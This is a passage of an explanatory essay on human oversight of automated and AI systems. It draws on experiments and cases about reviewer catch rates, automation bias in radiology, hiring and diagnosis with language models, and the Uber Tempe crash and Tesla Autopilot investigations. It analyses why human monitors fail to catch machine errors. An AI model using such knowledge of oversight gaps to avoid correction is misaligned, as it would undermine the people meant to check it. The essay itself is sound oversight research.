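*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, adds that human review is ineffective if it comes too late for anyone to undo the action. The framework therefore treats an action as refused if no reviewer can get to it in time. This rule is sensible for a bank transfer but less helpful for a car stopped in traffic, as happened in San Francisco when driverless cars' requests for help piled up.

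### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Organisations can save reviewers' time by referring only the cases in which the program has a low confidence score, but then no one reviews the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and refers half of these errors to a reviewer. If she catches 60 percent of the errors she sees, the overall error rate falls to 7 percent, or less far if she also overturns some correct decisions. Even if she caught every error she saw and overturned no correct decisions, the rate would still be 5 percent.

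Referral can still work better than reviewing everything. Suppose the program refers a fifth of all cases, consisting of 5 percent that are wrong and 15 percent that are right. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct ones, she adds 0.75 percentage points of error, for a final error rate of 7.75 percent. If she reviewed every case, the final rate would be 8.5 percent. She catches half as many errors with referral, but she also has far fewer chances to override a correct output.

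Referral also has to fit the reviewers' capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that the queue grows without end unless the system refers cases more slowly than reviewers can finish them. When there are too few reviewers, the system it proposes tolerates more errors so that it can refer fewer cases.

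All of this assumes that low confidence scores identify errors. A credit program that has read the wrong income from a payslip may still have a very high confidence score, because nothing in its data looks unusual. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested the assumption with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. When they used confidence to choose between the model's answers and people's answers, accuracy rose only from 68.9 percent to 69.3 percent. The possible gain was also small, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions.

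Cases that are hard for a program may also be hard for people. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7 percent of the time, while people without assistance were right only 28.4 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues tested referral in 260 set-ups. Even with the best-performing rule for each set-up, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

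### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers have used MABA-MABA lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", to divide work between people and machines. Such a list might include flexibility and understanding of context as human strengths, and speed and consistency as machine strengths. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of adding a person to an automated process on the assumption that the person and the machine will make up for each other's weaknesses.

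People and machines can make each other perform worse. A slow reviewer holds up a fast program, and her biases can make its results less consistent. The program's speed may also leave her no time to consider the context she was supposed to understand better than the program.

Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. These people were right on only 20.6 percent of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7 percent for people without help. They did better on the questions that Sonnet had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and looking at that figure alone would have hidden how much worse they did on the questions Sonnet got wrong. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't prove that the suggestions caused these differences.

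Taking control away from a machine can also make matters worse. Crootof and colleagues describe the destroyer USS *John McCain*, whose captain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode in 2017. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let the helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. Neither helmsman saw that the wrong station was in control, because the notice showing this was too small. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Someone working from a list of human strengths would have recommended a captain who could take over, but would not have learned from the list what manual mode did.

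### Does a human presence leave reliability untouched?

Some critics object that adding a human reviewer does not make an unreliable system reliable. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that a human in the loop does not even make good decisions more likely, because a person can wrongly override a machine as well as wrongly trust it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) mentions a more fundamental problem, which is that organisations often adopt these systems because they are meant to make better decisions than human experts, and then expect human experts to find the systems' mistakes.

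The objection is correct about the system but not necessarily about the whole procedure. The officer's review doesn't change how often the program is wrong, but the bank in the first row of the table makes about half as many wrong decisions with her as without her. She doesn't have to be more accurate than the program to help. The people in Shi and colleagues' study were slightly less accurate than Sonnet but still correctly answered many questions it got wrong. The critics are right, though, that her presence is no evidence that she improves anything. Whether she does depends on her two rates, and Crootof and colleagues report that people in the loop are often ineffective in practice.

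Defenders of human review can also argue that reviewers do more than correct individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the possible interventions they list include halting a process and retraining a system.

A reviewer can limit harm even with a low catch rate. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and ten of those would each cause a family to lose its home. If the reviewer catches only these ten, her catch rate is 10 percent, but she has prevented the worst of the damage. To do this, she has to recognise the serious cases and reach them in time.

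A reviewer can also have a failing system stopped, which may require even less of her. If she notices only one error in ten, and her misses are independent, she has a better than 99 percent chance of noticing at least one of 50 errors. Michigan's error-prone MIDAS system would have given a reviewer many chances to notice one. But if all 50 errors have a cause she cannot see, she will miss them all. She also needs the authority to stop the system, or quick access to someone who has it.

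Finally, her reports can help engineers repair the program, which does make the system itself more reliable. Suppose they show that half of the 10 percent program's errors come from misreading the payslips of people who are paid weekly. Correcting that fault reduces the error rate to 5 percent, below the 8.5 percent she achieved by reviewing every case. If she kept reviewing every case at the same two rates, she would raise it to 6.75 percent. The bank would do better to have her check a sample and look for new faults.

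The number of reports, however, is a poor guide to how the program is doing. Naito points out that an institution can respond only to the errors it observes. Suppose the 10 percent program makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers catch 60 percent of them, they report 60 and miss 40. If the number of recommendations doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 30 percent of the errors, they again report 60 but miss 140. To find the missed errors, the bank would have to recheck a random sample of the recommendations its reviewers approved.

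## How well do people catch machine errors in experiments?

Few experiments report a catch rate and a false-override rate. Most compare the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

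The experiments measured performance on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

A bank that is legally required to have a person decide should compare an officer using the program with an officer working alone. If the program could run by itself, the bank should compare the officer and program working together against the program alone. The results depend heavily on whether the person or the program is better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that where people were more accurate than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was more accurate,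 adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One of the pooled studies illustrates this because it used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People classifying images of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

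With the birds, the AI was wrong on 27 images in 100 and the final answers were wrong on 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63 percent. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31 in 100, so people must have replaced at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. If so, human review works best where there is least reason to automate. It will probably work poorly in an organisation that buys a program because it outperforms the staff, unless the staff have information that the program lacks.

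Results also varied widely between experiments. Almost all of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular system. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as a loan officer does. For tasks such as writing text or making images, the estimate was a gain of 0.19, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

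The experiments are now several years old, and most of them tested AI that could classify or predict but not write. The overall loss isn't limited to these older models, although fewer than one in ten of the latest results measure it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that newer systems were easier to work with. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and continually updated meta-analysis by the same team, still finds a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone, based on the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone. It also finds a gain of 0.53 over people alone, based on 1,955 results.

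### Reviewers who know no more than the machine

A pooled average cannot show whether reviewers intervene in the right cases. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this in autumn 2021 with 292 people in Switzerland, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. They could choose to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers kept the two estimates almost identical and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

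Sele and Chugunova asked participants to choose between a model's estimate and a person's. A randomly assigned group of 108 had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while the other 184 participants could adjust it first. Participants who could not make adjustments chose the model 66 percent of the time, and those who could chose it 7 percentage points more often. But the final predictions of the group that could make adjustments were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the other group.

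Participants changed 63 percent of the estimates they received, so the small loss of 0.6 percentiles did not come from simply accepting them. But they adjusted the worst estimates less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60 percent of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64 percent of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if its error was large and 11.3 if it was small. They were also more confident in their predictions than people who could not change the estimates.

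Sele and Chugunova correctly conclude that their monitors failed as an "emergency brake", but it would have been very hard for them to succeed. An estimate was far off when a student had done much better or worse than the nine facts suggested, and the monitors saw only the same nine facts. They also got no feedback to learn from. The result reflects these limits more than the quality of the model, because the monitors would have been just as unable to recognise a better model's remaining errors.

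Reviewers can also change outcomes for some groups more than others. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants awaiting trial, and showed some of them a risk-assessment program's score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the program did alone. Seeing it also raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

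The participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their predictions. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes similar findings from real courts. In one study of bail, the racial gap in incarceration widened after a risk assessment came into use. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. A program could therefore give two defendants the same score and still contribute to unequal treatment once a judge had reviewed it.

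### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Radiologists are in a better position to catch errors than the students in Zurich because they can see the evidence and have trained for years to interpret it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions about breast X-rays. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting such findings. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

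| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Error rate this implies when 30% of suggestions are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula for the error rate after review to the other two columns. It implies that the very experienced radiologists would have been wrong about as often as the made-up suggestions, which were wrong in 30 percent of the 40 cases, and that the other two groups would have been wrong more often. Experience more than doubled the share of errors caught, but even the best group missed more than half of them.

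According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without any suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult to rate anyway, so we don't know how much of the drop the suggestions caused.

A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Nine readers are too few for precise estimates, but the false alarms clearly affected the inexperienced readers most.

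People may find it harder to catch a machine's error when it wrongly reports that nothing is wrong than when it raises a false alarm, because they have nothing in particular to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 percent to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, and a radiologist can't decide to overrule the AI about a suspicious spot without looking at it.

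These findings are about the readers, so a better image-reading program would not make them obsolete. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and readers would presumably respond similarly whichever program made the mistake. A better program would make fewer mistakes, but readers might miss a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect.

### Professionals who oversee biased recommendations

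People may also fail to correct a machine because they agree with its bias or have biases of their own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, more than half of whom often used decision-support software at work.

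Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic problems and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more problems or repaid more. One group decided without AI. A second group saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

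The warning made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI it came from. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

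Even this weak influence changed the decisions. The professionals who decided alone favoured women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. An auditor who checked only how often reviewers disagreed with the program would have thought them very independent and might have missed that the program had reversed their gender bias.

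Gaudeul and colleagues also report *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it agrees with one's existing preferences. They say the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicants they liked, and followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched their preferences. But their own estimates suggest a simpler explanation, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The professionals seem to have given some weight to the grades and kept applying their own preferences as before.

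De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a clearer case of selective correction from courts in Maryland, where human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too short and others too long. For violent offences, judges tended to follow the recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Similarly, a loan officer who is suspicious of self-employed applicants may catch many of the program's mistaken approvals of their loans but few of its mistaken refusals.

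The advice may carry more weight when a reviewer has no other reason to prefer one applicant. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants saw suggestions with varying degrees of racial bias, then chose three of five job candidates to interview. Their choices reflected the bias, as the headline indicates. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow a biased suggestion without choosing anyone who looked less qualified.

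Some of the professionals in the European study may have seen nothing wrong with following a biased AI. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer's point of view, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether its decisions and their own had been right.

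### Child-welfare workers who resisted corrupted scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a mistake in a real system. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a program to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The program used public records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If it estimated a high enough risk that a child would have to be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

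The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros for information that was in the records, such as a family's earlier contact with public services. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores that workers had seen up to the end of 2017. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately giving false scores to people deciding about children at risk.

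The workers did use the program. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. But they did not rely on the score alone. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the fault had lowered the score by more than 12 points.

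The workers were much better at noticing when the program had missed danger than when it had exaggerated it. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the program labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, so the 57 percent were not necessarily all errors. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable tendency to discount inflated scores.

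These results treat the corrected score as the right answer, although it was itself only a prediction. Social workers' decisions after an investigation about whether to provide services to the family offer a partial check. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they decided to provide services in more than half of the investigations where that score had been too low, and in 15 percent of the others. The hotline workers had evidently identified families who needed help, rather than agreeing by chance with corrected scores they never saw.

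The workers had several advantages over the participants in most laboratory experiments. They knew what the caller had reported, which the program did not use. They had access to the county's records and time to find the correct information where the program had used a zero. They had also learned the job before the program existed, so they knew how to assess a family from raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably contributed to the result, although a retrospective study cannot separate their effects.

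Experience may be the hardest of these advantages to preserve. Someone who joined the hotline after 2016 would have learned the work with a score already on the screen, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether such a person would do equally well. The kind of error also mattered. A person can look up a missing record, but neither the hotline workers nor the students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could know what would happen. A loan officer can likewise check whether the program has the wrong income, but is closer to the students' position when the program has the right income and makes a bad forecast.

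### Doctors who use language models

Doctors working with language models have some of the same advantages, since they can reason from a patient's symptoms and consult other references. But they don't always make good use of the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

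Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the 16-point gap is out of date, but the doctors' failure to benefit from a stronger diagnostician is a finding about the doctors. Perhaps they trusted it too little or did not know how to question it. There is evidence of too little trust among radiologists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A reviewer who did the same would have a high false-override rate.

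*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a more recent trial, tested the opposite danger. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using language models that included how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of them the original recommendations and the other half a version with errors inserted for three of the six cases.

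The doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Qazi (2026) calls the comparison group "unassisted" in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk about this research, but according to the trial's abstract that group received error-free advice. The trial therefore shows that the doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it does not show that they would have done better without a language model.

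The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent in the group whose advice included planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice was sound, it was right in about 62 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is much better than even the most experienced radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. But some doctors in the second group may not have consulted the advice at all, so the estimate may include errors they avoided without seeing them.

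ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now, though this matters less than in the GPT-4 trial because the researchers planted the errors themselves. However, the persuasiveness of models' natural mistakes may have changed since then. A clear error inserted on purpose may also be easier to spot than one the model reached through plausible reasoning.

A model can generally help less experienced people more, and perhaps harm them more too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports on 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students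 whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently noticed its influence without knowing whether it had helped.

### Do explanations and independent judgments help?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's recommendations nor showing how confident it was made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An explanation might help a reviewer notice a bad recommendation. If the credit program showed that it had refused an applicant because of her low income, and her payslip showed a high one, the loan officer would know what to correct. But the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment saw how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had affected an applicant's grade, and they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one.

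Explanations also did little to stop radiologists from following incorrect AI suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), radiologists assessed mammograms with no explanation of the AI's suggestions, a partial one or an extensive one. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to influence the radiologists' attitude to AI beforehand, but this had little effect either. An explanation can even do harm by making a wrong answer more persuasive, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical research.

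The form of the explanation may matter, however, and language models can give much fuller explanations than older systems could. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several forms of explanation, and a diagnosis alone, among radiologists. They did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A doctor can check each step against the patient's file, which she cannot do with a list of numerical weights, but this helps only if the mistake appears in the reasoning.

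Another approach is to make reviewers commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a program that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Users of the real program see its assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they agree with it 96.8 percent of the time. Its predictions of reoffending are right only 18 percent of the time. Users may mostly be agreeing about inmates whom the program considers low-risk, so the high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they are careless, but it is hard to see how they could agree so often and still catch a large share of the program's errors.

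In the experiments, participants judged defendants with a supposed AI system that sometimes gave wrong assessments. These errors made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before making their own judgment. This supports asking for the person's judgment first. The result also fits the hotline workers' success, since they had the caller's information and knew how to assess a family without a score. But judging first doesn't give people knowledge they lack, and Sele and Chugunova's participants would still have had only nine facts about each student.

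Warning reviewers about particular cases takes less of their effort than having them do all the work themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, the doctors assessed six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

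The warnings, which the researchers describe as a nudge, also gave the doctors new information. Each rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families, so the doctors in effect had a second opinion on every recommendation. Other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer. They may be less useful when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, because different models often get the same questions wrong, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis, which would give the doctor one more reason to accept it.

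## What happened when drivers were asked to supervise self-driving cars?

The doctors in these trials worked from written cases and had several minutes to think about each one. Someone supervising a self-driving car has less information and less time. The car continuously makes small decisions, nearly all of them right, and the driver has to notice a wrong one and correct it within seconds.

### Who has to watch the road

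SAE International, an engineering organisation, sorts driving technology into six levels in a standard called J3016. The levels mainly describe how the car and the driver divide the work, though people often read them as a ranking of how capable a car is.

| Level | What the technology does | Who must watch the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency, at most | The driver |
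| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | The system, but the driver must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions and can bring the car to safety by itself | The system |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The system |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and an automated driving system begins at Level 3. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both Level 2. They may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without a mistake, but the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time. Companies that test Level 4 systems on public roads usually employ safety drivers, who have to watch just as closely. Both kinds of driver are on the loop, because the car keeps going if they do nothing.

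### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who monitor industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets worse at it, yet she has to take over when something unusual is happening and she needs more skill than normal. She also has to stay alert until then. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens.

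Improving a self-driving car may not make the car and its supervising driver safer together, because the driver may pay less attention. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 95 percent of these mistakes. They crash once every 20,000 miles. If an improved car makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver relaxes and catches half of them, they still crash once every 20,000 miles. If the driver's catch rate falls only to 80 percent, they crash once every 50,000 miles, so the improvement is worth having. How far attention drops therefore has to be measured, and it may differ between drivers and between cars.

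Drivers also need time to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, and longer if they were holding a phone. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car would travel about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds.

Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that a typical driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when busy with another task. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 metres in the first case and 190 in the second. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds, enough to travel about 800 metres at that speed. Drivers may also not drive well immediately after taking the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator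 needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Most of these experiments measure response time from the moment the car alerts the driver to take over. This makes them a good guide to Level 3, but at Level 2 the car may not detect the problem and so may not alert the driver. She then has to notice the danger herself before she can respond.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and a safety driver was sitting behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental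 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | The safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
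| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object again and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has taken over | Begins to steer left |

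The car was going 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit Herzberg, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The system detected Herzberg early enough but could not correctly predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would probably continue along their own lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for people crossing the road in unexpected places, but had not built its software to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

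Uber had also set the system to wait one second before braking hard, because it worried that the car would otherwise make violent manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist. The safety driver was supposed to use that second to take over if the hazard was real, but the car did not alert her when the second began. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. The car did not brake hard even then, because Uber had programmed it not to use maximum braking when this could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

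Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated driving system was on, because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may be optimistic, but in an independent test on a closed course, an ordinary Volvo of the same model also either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

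Without these other protections, much depended on the safety driver. She had driven the route 73 times with the system engaged. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in these tests, a car covers more than half a kilometre in that time. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed otherwise. According to a video service's records, her account streamed a television show throughout the trip.

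The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds falls within that range, so even an attentive driver might have been too late to stop completely. But the NTSB concluded that such a driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and failing to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

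Uber's part in the crash looks larger given how it staffed and monitored the cars. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one driver with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and could have told the driver to put her phone away.

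Uber could also have found out about the phone from the camera that pointed at the driver in every car. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

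The NTSB described the driver's long periods of distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less well once they rely on it. It cited evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers and pilots, and research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Streaming a television show is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, and complacency does not excuse it, but it was a foreseeable risk of asking someone to watch the same roads for hours while the car drove.

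When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash without help from the driver.

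### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Uber could choose its safety drivers, train them for three weeks and record them at work. Tesla gives a similar job to anyone who buys its car and uses the driver assistance, and it has much less control over how they do it.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes. In 2022 it broadened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot might make drivers worse at supervising it.

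NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

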